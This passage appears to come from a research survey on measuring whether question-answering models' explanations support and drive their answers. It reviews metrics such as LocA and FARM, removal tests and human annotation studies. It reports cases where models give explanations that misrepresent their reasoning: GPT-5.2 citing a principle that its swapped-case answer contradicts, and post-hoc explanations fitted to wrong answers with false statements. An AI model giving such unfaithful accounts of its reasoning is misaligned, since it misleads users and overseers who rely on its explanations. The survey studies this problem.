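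*A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models* (2021) gives a more extreme example. Four models correctly answered "Nobel Prize" when asked what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of, and the researchers extracted the words that mattered most to each model's answer. For BERT, a widely used language model, these were just the words "Nobel Prize". That would count as inside under LocA, but it gives a reader no reason to believe the answer. The extracted words included the model's own answer so often that the researchers compared them with human selections twice, with and without the answer's words.

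For multi-hop questions, LocA checks at most the last hop. A system that displayed only the sentence about the Kalahari's area would get full credit without showing that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari. The problem is worse for comparison questions. If a question asks whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the sentences giving their birth years will probably name both men, so the explanation would contain both possible answers even though it supports only one.

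"Yes" and "no" answers have no location in the text. Yang and colleagues found that they made up 6% of a sample of 100 HotpotQA answers. If A includes them and they count as neither inside nor outside, a perfect system could score at most about 0.94. In the 2022 study, the reference answers and facts scored 0.998, so the string-matching version must have left these questions out or counted them as inside. Either way, the score does not measure the quality of explanations for yes/no answers.

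The easiest way to maximise LocA is to display everything. The artificial system that does this is one of five that Schuff and colleagues built from the annotations of HotpotQA's hidden test set:

| Answers | Displayed facts | Sentences per question | Explanation F1 | Joint F1 | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reference | 2.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Correct | All | 41.3 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
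| Correct | Random | 2.4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| Random | Reference | 2.4 | 1.000 | 0.019 | 0.121 |
| Random | Random | 2.4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.107 |

LocA is the same for the reference explanation, which averages 58 words, as for a display of 924 words. Joint F1 is lower for the longer display because very few of its sentences are in the reference, which makes precision very low. Explanation F1 has the opposite limitation, since the reference facts get a perfect score even when the answer next to them is a random stretch of text.

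The table also shows that LocA does not fall to zero when answers and explanations are unrelated. Random answers score about 0.11 with random facts, more than correct answers do, probably because a random answer can be a word or phrase that occurs in many sentences. One leaderboard system, S2G-large, scored only 0.12, so it is hard to tell from LocA alone whether its explanations were unrelated to its answers or the strings failed to match.

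### From location to entailment

LocA seems to have been used mainly by the people who proposed it. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, repeats the original formula and notes that its motivation is specific to systems that extract answers from text. Mavi and colleagues list an older, related check called "answer recall", which records whether any paragraph retrieved by a search component contains the answer. It evaluates the search rather than the explanation a user sees.

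Another approach checks whether the explanation entails the answer, rather than where the answer appears. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022) trains a small "student" model on explanations from a larger "teacher". The explanations are passages of source text with added notes, called markup, that make each sentence understandable by itself. To test consistency, the researchers turned each question and predicted answer into the statement *The answer to "[question]" is "[predicted answer]"*. They then used a separate model, trained to recognise entailment, to decide whether the explanation entailed it.

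On QuoRef, a dataset whose questions often depend on what a pronoun refers to, 64% of the student's explanations entailed its answers, compared with 47% of the teacher's with markup and 36% without it. On SQuAD, the figures were 81% for the student and about 76% for the teacher with or without markup. The markup helped the teacher most on QuoRef, where a sentence taken out of its paragraph is most likely to contain an unexplained "he" or "it".

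Entailment fits the definition of consistency better than location does. It applies to yes/no answers, and it should reject 117,910 km² as the area of the desert. But the result depends on the accuracy of the model that judges entailment. The test also does not penalise length, so an explanation consisting of the whole source could pass.

### Answers in a language model's own words

The original LocA cannot be calculated for an answer that a language model writes itself, because the answer has no position in the source. String matching can still check whether the answer appears in the explanation, but it can miss answers that the explanation supports and accept answers that it contradicts. If a model answers "nearly a million square kilometres" and displays a sentence containing "900,000 km²", the answer counts as outside although the sentence supports it. A reasoning trace will usually state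 the answer somewhere, whether or not it supports it. InstructGPT's explanation about Atzerodt and Johnson mentioned both men, so its answer would have counted as inside even though the dates in the explanation contradicted it.

Having the model quote its evidence solves part of the problem. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that the strongest models could mostly quote reliably from a document, except on a dataset called Evidence Inference, possibly because its documents are long. A program can check whether a quotation occurs in the source. If the model was told to copy a short answer, the program can also check whether the quotation contains it. This resembles the original setting and has the other weaknesses of using answer location.

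Looking for the answer's text in the evidence does not help when the two are in different languages. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) adapts HotpotQA to 24 languages, assigning a language to each paragraph independently of the question. The answer is always in the question's language, but for 99.8% of the validation questions at least one relevant paragraph is in another language.

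One example has a question in Portuguese and evidence in Swedish and Dutch. The answer is *Animorphs*, a book series whose title is spelled the same in all three languages, so string matching would find it. String matching would often miss a country's name, because the spelling can change between languages. Overlap scores for the supporting facts still work, because each supporting sentence keeps its paragraph and sentence number in translation.

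## Experiments that change the evidence or the explanation

Overlap and location scores use only what a system has already returned, so they cannot show whether the answer would have been the same without the displayed facts. To find out, researchers have to change the input or the explanation and run the system again. With systems that select supporting facts, they remove sentences from the text. They can also rewrite the explanation or alter the question when testing language models.

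### The fact-removal score

Schuff and colleagues proposed the fact-removal score, FARM, in the same 2020 paper as LocA. It needs no human reference either. The procedure is:

1. Run the system on every question, and record its answer and the facts it selects.
2. Rank the facts by the relevance the system predicted for them.
3. Remove up to k of the selected facts, starting with the most relevant. If the explanation has k facts or fewer, remove them all.
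4. Ask the question again with the shortened text, and work out the share of answers that changed. This is c_rel(k).
5. Go back to the full text, remove up to k facts from outside the explanation, and ask again. The share of changed answers is c_irr(k).
6. Compute FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k)).

Ideally the answer always changes in step 4 and never in step 5, which gives a score of 1. The Ghanzi output would score badly because removing its two displayed sentences would probably leave the answer at 900,000 km², a figure the system copied from a sentence it did not display. Removing that undisplayed sentence would change the answer.

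Schuff and colleagues set k to 4, which they give as the largest number of facts in any HotpotQA reference explanation, although the question about the dead singer's former band has five. They started from a 2019 system by Qi and colleagues. Removing explanation facts changed 77.06% of its answers, and removing other facts changed 16.39%, so FARM(4) is 0.7706 / 1.1639, or 66.2%. The original HotpotQA baseline scored 50.1%.

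FARM can give the same score to models that behave very differently. If a model's answer changes after any removal at all, both shares are 1 and FARM is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, even though these changes provide no information about its explanations. A model with c_rel = 0.5 and c_irr = 0 also scores 0.5, but its answers depend on the explanation half the time and never on the removed outside facts. Subtracting c_irr from c_rel would instead give 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Both shares are therefore worth looking at alongside the combined score.

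With k = 4, the test usually deletes the whole explanation but only about a tenth of the remaining sentences, so c_irr probably understates how much the answer depends on text outside the explanation. Deleting the whole explanation at once also cannot show that one of its facts was unused. A system that displays everything has no facts outside the explanation to remove, so its c_irr is zero.

### Select and Forget, and the coupling regulariser

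Schuff and colleagues also modified the 2019 system in two ways, to tie its answers more closely to its explanations.

The Select and Forget architecture chooses the facts before it chooses the answer. It converts the question and paragraphs into two sets of encodings, which are lists of numbers representing the text. The model uses one set to select the relevant facts. In the other set, it replaces the encodings of all unselected facts with zeros, then looks for the answer in what is left.

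The coupling regulariser is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. It uses two probabilities from the model: p_a for the correct answer and p_e for the reference facts. There are four cases, each with a fixed cost:

- correct answer with the reference explanation: 0
- correct answer with another explanation: c₁
- wrong answer with the reference explanation: c₂
- wrong answer with another explanation: c₃

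The term weights each cost by the probability of its case:

J = p_a(1 − p_e)c₁ + (1 − p_a)p_e c₂ + (1 − p_a)(1 − p_e)c₃

The regulariser was meant to stop training from favouring the reference explanation even when the answer is wrong. This requires c₂ to be larger than c₃. But Schuff and colleagues chose the costs by trying 100 random settings, and the best values were 4.96, 2.02 and 3.10. With these values, raising p_e lowers J whether or not the answer is correct, so the regulariser still pushes the system towards the reference explanation when its answer is wrong. It most strongly discourages a correct answer with a different explanation.

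The results for all four models, in percent, were:

| Model | Answer exact match | Joint F1 | c_rel(4) | c_irr(4) | FARM(4) | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 system | 49.5 | 52.5 | 77.1 | 16.4 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Select and Forget | 46.1 | 50.7 | 86.1 | 13.9 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Regulariser | 49.7 | 49.7 | 81.7 | 11.4 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Both | 46.4 | 49.0 | 84.6 | 10.4 | 76.6 | 75.6 |

The 2019 system has the best joint F1 and the worst FARM and LocA, while the combined model has the worst joint F1 and the best FARM and LocA. Select and Forget lowered exact match by 3.4 points, and the regulariser did not lower it. In a user study, people judged the correctness of both modified systems' answers more accurately than the original's.

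However, some of the improvement comes from longer explanations and from how the regulariser was tuned. The regularised model's recall of the reference facts rose from 85.3% to 93.3% while its precision fell from 78.0% to 66.8%, so it was displaying more sentences. That makes an answer more likely to fall inside the explanation and gives FARM more explanation facts to remove. Schuff and colleagues also chose the regulariser's costs by the share of answers inside the displayed facts, which is the main component of LocA.

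For Select and Forget, the share of answers in undisplayed sentences fell by 10 points, from 11.6% to 1.5%, but the share in displayed sentences rose by only 4.2 points. The rest of the drop was offset by an increase in answers that count as neither, which LocA penalises less. The rise in c_rel from 77% to 86% is better evidence that the architecture made answers depend more on the displayed facts.

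### Does masking keep the other facts out?

Schuff and colleagues say Select and Forget ensures that the model uses only information in the explanation to predict the answer. The masking probably does not guarantee this, because it happens after the model has encoded the whole text, when each word's representation can already contain information from other words. For example, if the model selects the sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and discards the one giving the desert's area, the encoding of "Kalahari" may still contain information about the area.

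The value of c_irr fits this suspicion. If facts outside the explanation had no influence, removing them would never change the answer, but it changed 13.9% of answers, not much less than the 16.4% for the original system.

Besides leakage through the encodings, the answer may change because FARM reruns the whole system, including the selection step. Removing an unselected sentence may change which facts the model selects, and the new selection may change the answer. Keeping the original selection fixed during the rerun would separate the two effects, because any answer that still changed would have depended on unselected text.

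Another result is suggestive but weak. When Select and Forget selected none of the reference facts, it still gave exactly the right answer 20.6% of the time. This happened for only 1.8% of questions, or about 130. Some of the right answers could also be lucky "yes" or "no" guesses, or rest on good evidence that the annotators did not mark.

A stricter design passes only the selected text to a separate model, which encodes it from scratch. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, regard such systems as faithful by construction, provided the selecting and answering parts are independent. Select and Forget does not meet that condition. With separate models, the text of an unselected sentence could no longer leak into the encoding of a selected one, but the first model could still pass information to the second through its choice of sentences, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations.

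### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each label. Its removal tests measure the model's confidence rather than counting changed answers. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its own prediction after reading the full input x, and let r be the explanation, a part of x. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

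sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model lost confidence without the explanation. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means the model was nearly as confident with the explanation alone.

FARM's c_rel is a coarser version of comprehensiveness, but FARM has no counterpart to sufficiency. This is a shortcoming because sufficiency comes closer to measuring support. It tests whether the explanation alone leads the model to the answer, and the Ghanzi explanation would almost certainly fail that test.

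DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each input by importance, removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and averaged the drop in the model's confidence. As a control, they removed random words. On MultiRC, whose questions draw on several sentences, random removal lowered confidence by 0.029. Removing the words ranked highest by LIME, a method that estimates importance by repeatedly perturbing the input, lowered it by 0.213. Ranking words by the model's attention weights, which many researchers had read as explanations, produced a drop of 0.036, only slightly more than random removal.

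On Evidence Inference, a dataset about clinical trials, the attention weights agreed far better with human annotations than the other methods (0.506 against 0.016 at most, on a scale up to 1). Yet removing the words with the highest weights raised the model's confidence by 0.002. The model was poor at the task, so it may have had little justified confidence to lose. Still, its explanations resembled the human ones without mattering much to its predictions, which can't be detected from overlap scores alone.

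### The disconnected-reasoning probe

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) remove the reference facts rather than the facts the system selected. They do this to test whether a model connects those facts or just finds each one separately, which they call disconnected reasoning.

Their example is a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent that year. If no other paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, a model can answer "India" without using the Cold War's start date.

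The probe asks the question twice, hiding a different one of the two supporting paragraphs each time, and keeps the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer is correct, the model did not need to see the two paragraphs together. When a question has more than two supporting facts, the probe tries every way of dividing them into two groups, and one successful division is enough to count as disconnected reasoning. For each question, the model's probe score is capped at its ordinary score.

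Trivedi and colleagues tested XLNet, then a recent large language model. It had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, and disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. A much simpler baseline had an F1 of 60.2, and disconnected reasoning left roughly the same number of points unexplained. On a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the baseline, but only 3 of those points required connecting the paragraphs. As a check, they built a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect them. As expected, it scored nearly the same on the probe as on the ordinary questions.

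The probe also shows that a system can closely match the reference explanation, and so get a high explanation F1, without linking the facts in it. After training on the probe's inputs, XLNet identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7, even though it never saw both paragraphs at once.

FARM(4) would not detect that an explanation includes a sentence the model did not use. Suppose a model answers "India" from the independence paragraph alone but also displays the Cold War sentence. FARM(4) removes both sentences, the answer changes, and the explanation gets full credit. The probe would show that the answer stays the same without the Cold War paragraph.

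To make such shortcuts less useful, Trivedi and colleagues added versions of each question with a supporting paragraph missing. A model gets credit only if it also recognises that these versions lack the necessary information. With this change, the answer F1 that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

### Rewriting a language model's explanation

A free-text explanation has no list of selected sentences to delete, so researchers have tested language models in other ways. The three studies below use multiple-choice, yes/no or arithmetic questions rather than HotpotQA, so their figures may not apply to multi-hop questions.

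Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, apply two tests from earlier work that involve rewriting the explanation. For example, after a model chooses option (a) and explains why, the same model rewrites the explanation in a new session to favour option (b). The researchers then give it the question with the rewritten explanation and check whether its answer changes to (b).

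One version accepts any change of answer. It averages the result with those of two other checks, one of which blacks out important words to test whether the model detects that it no longer has enough information. The other version allows only minimal edits and requires the answer to change to the intended option.

Dhaini and colleagues ran both tests on four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, across six datasets. The tests disagreed on whether an explanation was faithful in about half of cases. Part of this disagreement comes from the scoring, because the averaged score has no natural pass mark and they counted only about the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. If the minimal-edit test passed half of the explanations, the verdicts would conflict half of the time even if they were unrelated. If it passed nearly all of them, the verdicts would have to conflict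 on about three quarters.

The study's main purpose was to find which explanations work best as examples in a prompt. Choosing those that scored highest on either test raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point compared with choosing at random.

The rewriting tests measure how a model responds to an explanation in its prompt, not what produced its original answer. The models in this study answered first and explained afterwards, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A model that follows any text it receives would pass even if it had invented its original explanation. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers had it explain the correct answer instead, so at least some explanations were for answers the model had not given.

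The minimal-edit version includes a step that is close to a test of support. Before any rewriting, the model answers the question using its original explanation as the source text, and it may reply "unknown". If it reaches the same answer again, the explanation was enough for the model that wrote it, though it may not be enough for other readers.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) changes the question and keeps the explanation the same. If an explanation shows how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

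The observer is another language model, called the predictor. It sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, and guesses how the model will answer the altered one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

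If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33% of the possible improvement. An explanation that only restates the answer should add little, because the predictor already has the answer.

The questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, come from seven datasets of structured records. Mayne and colleagues made each altered question from another real record that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors.

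Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain averaged 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

Some failures are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

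Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. That knowledge seems to account for only a small part of the gain, however, since explanations from other families produced most of it.

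### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each word of the question influenced the answer and how much it influenced the explanation. If the explanation is based on the same evidence as the answer, the words should rank similarly in both.

They measured similarity with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The study covers over 85,000 answers by two small Llama models to multiple-choice questions, with about five explanations for each. For one question about sails, the model chose "windy". The explanation with the highest correlation, 0.25, was that wind fills sails. The one with the lowest, 0.08, was about calm seas.

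The results depend heavily on the method used to estimate a word's influence. With LIME, the average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model and dataset. With a gradient-based method, which uses the model's internal sensitivity to each word, it was between 0.39 and 0.46. The LIME correlations for correct and incorrect answers differed by no more than 0.011.

The two methods also differed in which explanations they ranked best, choosing the same one for only about 20% of 10,880 questions. Admoni and colleagues describe the overall agreement as moderate, but with five explanations per question, two unrelated rankings would also share a top choice 20% of the time. The reported agreement among the top three, about 60%, is also what chance would produce. Training a model to score better under one method improved its score only slightly under the other. A single correlation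 is therefore a poor reason to prefer one explanation to another.

### Redundant facts, unnatural inputs and memory

Removal tests can give the wrong result when another sentence contains the same information as the one removed. To see how common this is in HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers examine 115 paragraphs other than the supporting ones, and only two could replace a supporting paragraph. For example, one question asks whether Greg Costikyan had the same profession as John Dolmayan. Without Dolmayan's biography, a reader can still learn that he plays the drums from a paragraph about the band System of a Down. However, the check covered replacements for whole paragraphs, while FARM removes single sentences, and sentences within a paragraph may well repeat each other more often.

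Deleting text can also produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, so an answer may change because the input is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Trivedi and colleagues addressed this by briefly training their models on 1% or 5% of the altered inputs, which barely changed the results. In FARM, c_irr roughly indicates how much an arbitrary deletion disturbs the model. The risk is greater for ERASER's sufficiency test, which deletes everything except the explanation and may leave a few disconnected words. Mayne and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using real records as their altered questions.

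Answers recalled from memory are a growing problem for these experiments. The systems that Schuff and colleagues tested copied their answers from the text, so they could not return the Kalahari's area once every mention of it was removed. A large language model may have learned the figure in training and still give the same answer, in which case the explanation would score worse on c_rel even if it supports the answer. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can also unfairly penalise a model that has already learned one of the facts, even if it connects the facts correctly. Questions about invented people and places would help, since no model could have learned the answers in advance.

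### Dependence without support, and the reverse

Even a flawless removal test would measure only whether the answer depends on the explanation, and an answer can depend on an explanation that contradicts it. Suppose a system wrongly treats the person with the later birth year as older. Asked whether Atzerodt or Johnson was older, it displays their birth years, which show that Johnson was, but answers Atzerodt. Removing the birth years would change the answer, so the explanation would do well on FARM. The input-attribution test could also give a high score, because the same two dates influence both the answer and the explanation.

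An explanation can also score well on the altered-question test without giving any reason to believe the answer. If a model explains that it always picks the first country in the text, a predictor can guess its answers to the altered questions almost perfectly.

In the opposite case, an explanation supports the answer but the answer does not depend on it. Mayne and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to choose between letting a car continue straight, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who accepts that principle would reach the same answer, so the explanation is consistent with the answer. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

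## Studies in which annotators check generated explanations

Several research teams have checked by hand whether a language model's explanation supports its answer. Their labels show how often a wrong answer comes with an explanation that supports it. A careful reader can catch most mistakes from the explanation alone if this is rare, but has to go back to the sources if it is common.

### InstructGPT's explanations in 2022

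Ye and Durrett tested 250 items from each of three datasets. They built one of the datasets from sentences such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student". Each question comes with four pairs of sentences like these, one for each combination of two verbs and two professions. To answer "Who hangs out with a student?", a model has to link two sentences, because the text also mentions someone who hangs out with a plumber and someone who agrees with a student.

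The explanations for these questions nearly always followed a fixed pattern, so a program could check them with simple rules. An explanation was factual if both its statements appeared word for word in the text. To be consistent, it had to link the two statements, lead to the person in the answer, and use the verb and profession from the question. That last requirement is close to what Chu and colleagues later called alignment, so the consistency rule is stricter than closure alone.

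For the other two datasets, e-SNLI and the version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs, the authors read the explanations and labelled them by hand. They deliberately made the HotpotQA set hard by filling half of it with questions that a model had answered wrongly when prompted without explanations. On 100 explanations that more than one author labelled, their factuality labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. (Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.) They report no kappa for consistency. They did not label factuality on e-SNLI because its explanations often rely on common knowledge that is not in the text.

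The results for InstructGPT, in percent, were:

| Task | Explanation | Accuracy | Factual | Consistent | Factuality matches correctness | Consistency matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Before answer | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Synthetic | After answer | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 | 89.6 | 57.2 |
| HotpotQA | Before answer | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 68.4 |
| HotpotQA | After answer | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 67.2 |
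| e-SNLI | After answer | 62.0 | – | 98.8 | – | 62.0 |

The last two columns give the share of items in which a right answer has an explanation labeled good or a wrong answer has one labeled bad.

When InstructGPT explained its answers to the synthetic questions after giving them, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent with the answers, but only 51.6% were factual. An explanation's factuality matched the correctness of the answer in 89.6% of cases. Its consistency matched correctness in 57.2%, barely more than the model's accuracy.

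The underlying counts can be calculated from the percentages. Of 250 answers, 137 were right, 238 had consistent explanations, and the two labels matched on 143. So 134 right answers and 104 wrong answers must have had consistent explanations, while 3 right answers and 9 wrong answers did not. That is 97.8% of right answers and 92.0% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Knowing only that an explanation was consistent would raise the estimated probability that the answer was right from 54.8% to 56.3%.

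The same calculation gives a very different result for factuality. The answer was right for 120 of the 129 factual explanations (93.0%) and for 17 of the 121 that were not factual (14.0%).

In one of the failures, the question was "Who calls a governor?" According to the text, Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor, and Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician. The model answered Tiffany, "because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." Once the model had given that answer, one false statement, that Nicholas is a governor, was enough to make the explanation support it. On these questions, an explanation that is both factual and consistent can lead only to the right answer, so a consistent explanation for a wrong answer must contain a false statement. All 104 such explanations did.

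Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers to each synthetic question until they found one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Rejecting inconsistent explanations could not have raised it nearly as much, because so few wrong answers had them.

All four models in the study wrote more consistent explanations for the synthetic questions when they answered first. OPT, the weakest case, rose from 47.2% consistent to 81.2%, probably because a model that has already answered can write its two-sentence explanation to fit the answer. On HotpotQA, however, InstructGPT's explanations were consistent 91.2% of the time when it explained first and 82.0% when it answered first. In one case where it answered first, it was asked where Mike DiNunno's basketball team is based. It answered "Cheshire Phoenix", the name of the team, and then explained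 that the Cheshire Phoenix is based in Ellesmere Port.

An inconsistent explanation can still be a useful warning that the answer is wrong. When InstructGPT explained before answering on HotpotQA, 22 of its 250 explanations were inconsistent, and 19 of those came with wrong answers. But it gave 95 wrong answers in all, so a reader who checked only for inconsistency would have missed 76 of them.

The e-SNLI result shows how easily an explanation can be consistent with its answer. One output for that task judged the sentence "Two people are outside a truck" to be true "because two people are outside a truck", although the workers were inside the truck.

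These models are long superseded, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to current ones. When text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, answered the synthetic questions before explaining, 83.2% of its explanations were factual and 96.4% were consistent.

### The 2026 study of multi-hop traces

In September 2026, Chu and colleagues reported human labels for 2,598 responses to multi-hop questions. The labels cover local soundness, alignment and closure, the three links they define.

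Two screeners first read 1,300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA to remove defective ones, so that a model would not be penalized when the evidence could not answer the question. A third screener settled their disagreements. Questions stayed in only if their evidence supported exactly one answer and the reference answer matched it. This left 866 questions: 278 of 300 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, 333 of 400 from HotpotQA and only 255 of 600 from MuSiQue. The most common defects were a missing link between relevant facts (165 questions) and an ambiguous or badly posed question (155). The results therefore describe clean questions with all the evidence supplied, an easier situation than most real searches.

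Three open-weight models answered every question: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B (8B and 32B mean 8 and 32 billion parameters). The prompt asked for numbered steps followed by an answer. Chu and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' extended thinking mode, and the traces had only about five steps each.

Two of six annotators labelled each response, and nobody saw more than one response to the same question. They worked in four passes and saw more at each stage:

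1. With the question, the evidence and the trace in view, they marked the steps that contribute something and decided whether each was sound.
2. With the same material, they decided whether the trace pursued what the question asked for.
3. They then saw the submitted answer and decided whether the trace established it.
4. Finally they saw the reference answer, and decided whether the submitted answer was correct and whether the trace would have established the reference answer.

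An annotator who knows the right answer can easily read it into a trace that doesn't quite reach it, and this order guards against that.

Chu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, and found 0.797 for closure, 0.739 for alignment, 0.726 for the soundness of steps and 0.990 for correctness. The annotators gave the same closure label to 97.7% of responses, but that figure is inflated because about 94% of the labels were positive. When one annotator marked a closure failure, the other agreed about 81% of the time. A seventh annotator reviewed the 31.7% of responses with any disagreement or a failed consistency check. Most of those disagreements concerned individual steps. Annotators disagreed about closure for only 2.3% of responses, so people seem to find it fairly easy to decide whether a trace supports its answer if they take its claims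 as given.

After review, 81.4% of answers were correct. Every step was sound in 79.3% of responses, the trace was sufficient (aligned and closed) in 88.0%, and 73.7% had both sound steps and a sufficient trace. The trace was not aligned in 190 responses and not closed in 134, with 11 failing both criteria.

Of the 313 insufficient responses, 145 were sound at every step. Chu and colleagues sort these by what went wrong:

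- In 69 responses, the trace established the right answer but the model submitted a different one. They call this answer decoupling.
- In 51, the trace pursued something other than what the question asked for (path deviation).
- In 25, the trace pursued the right target but did not establish the answer (incomplete reasoning).

In the film-director response, the trace supported *Moonstruck* but the answer was *Please Give*, which is a case of answer decoupling. A reader could catch this by comparing the last step with the answer, without opening a source. Path deviation is harder to notice because the answer follows from the trace, so the reader has to go back to the wording of the question.

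### Right and wrong answers compared

The counts in the study give a two-by-two table:

| | Sufficient trace | Insufficient trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2,086 | 28 | 2,114 |
| Incorrect answer | 199 | 285 | 484 |
| Total | 2,285 | 313 | 2,598 |

Traces were sufficient for 98.7% of correct answers and 41.1% of incorrect ones. Answers with sufficient traces were correct 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.9% for those with insufficient traces. Rejecting every answer with an insufficient trace would have caught 285 of the 484 mistakes and discarded 28 correct answers. This is a far better trade-off than consistency gave on the 2022 synthetic questions where the answer came before the explanation.

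The 199 mistakes such a reader would have missed all contain an unsound step, because a trace with all three links intact has to lead to the correct answer. Some may be fairly harmless refusals, where the model wrongly judged the evidence insufficient. Of the 936 unsound steps annotators found, 249 misjudged what the evidence covered, but it is unclear how many of those ended in a refusal.

Sufficiency is also a stricter standard than consistency, because it requires the trace to be aligned with the question. The published counts do not split closure by correctness, but they do limit the possible values. Closure failed in 134 responses. At most 28 of those had correct answers, because only 28 correct answers had insufficient traces, so between 106 and 134 incorrect answers lacked closure. The trace therefore established the answer for between 350 and 378 of the 484 incorrect answers, or 72%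 to 78%. Most wrong answers thus had a consistent explanation in the narrow sense, and a good part of the warning in the two-by-two table comes from traces that answered a different question.

In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, Laï-king and Paroubek (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B answer yes/no questions about clinical trial abstracts, such as whether the title identifies the study as randomised. The model wrote an explanation before each answer. One author then read 100 explanations for correct answers and judged 99 consistent with the abstract, the question and the answer.

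The same annotator graded each of those relations separately for 100 incorrect answers. Most of the mistakes came from misunderstanding the question, which resembles path deviation. Outright conflict between explanation and answer also occurred. For example, when asked whether an abstract clearly gave the precision of its main result, the model wrote that the abstract did not explicitly state the primary outcome, listed confidence intervals for two other results, and answered yes. Because the single annotator knew which answers were wrong, they may have looked harder for faults in those explanations.

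In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the answer from the end of each trace and asked annotators which multiple-choice option the reasoning supported, with "inconclusive" as a further choice. This prevents the submitted answer from influencing annotators, though those who know the subject may still fill a gap in the reasoning without noticing. Two annotators agreed on 80% of cases (kappa 0.7). They agreed less on whether the trace contained enough information (0.53) and whether it was logically coherent (0.39), so asking which answer follows seems to be the more reliable question.

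The human part of the study has only 72 annotations. To check more traces, Ovalle and colleagues gave the same task to a language model, which matched the annotators' shared answer on only 62.5% of 24 traces. Based on the model's choices, the reasoning supported a different answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of English responses and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean ones, across six open-weight models. Some of the difference between languages could come from translation, because they translated every trace into English before the check. They also kept only cases where the checking model chose one of the options, which excludes traces that support no answer.

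The reasoning supported an option other than the model's answer more often when that answer was wrong. For Qwen3-32B in English, this happened with 8.9% of wrong answers and about 1.2% of right ones. The second figure is calculated from the model's accuracy of 87.0% and its overall rate of 2.2%.

The table below shows the percentages of right and wrong answers whose explanations supported them, by each study's own standard. The counts for InstructGPT on HotpotQA were calculated in the same way as those for the synthetic questions.

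| Responses | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, synthetic questions, explanation first | 78.8 | 45.2 |
| InstructGPT, synthetic questions, answer first | 97.8 | 92.0 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA, explanation first | 98.1 | 80.0 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA, answer first | 95.6 | 66.1 |
| Three models on screened multi-hop questions, sufficiency | 98.7 | 41.1 |
| The same responses, closure alone | 98.7–100 | 72.3–78.1 |
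| Qwen3-32B, English multiple choice, checked by a model | 98.8 | 91.1 |

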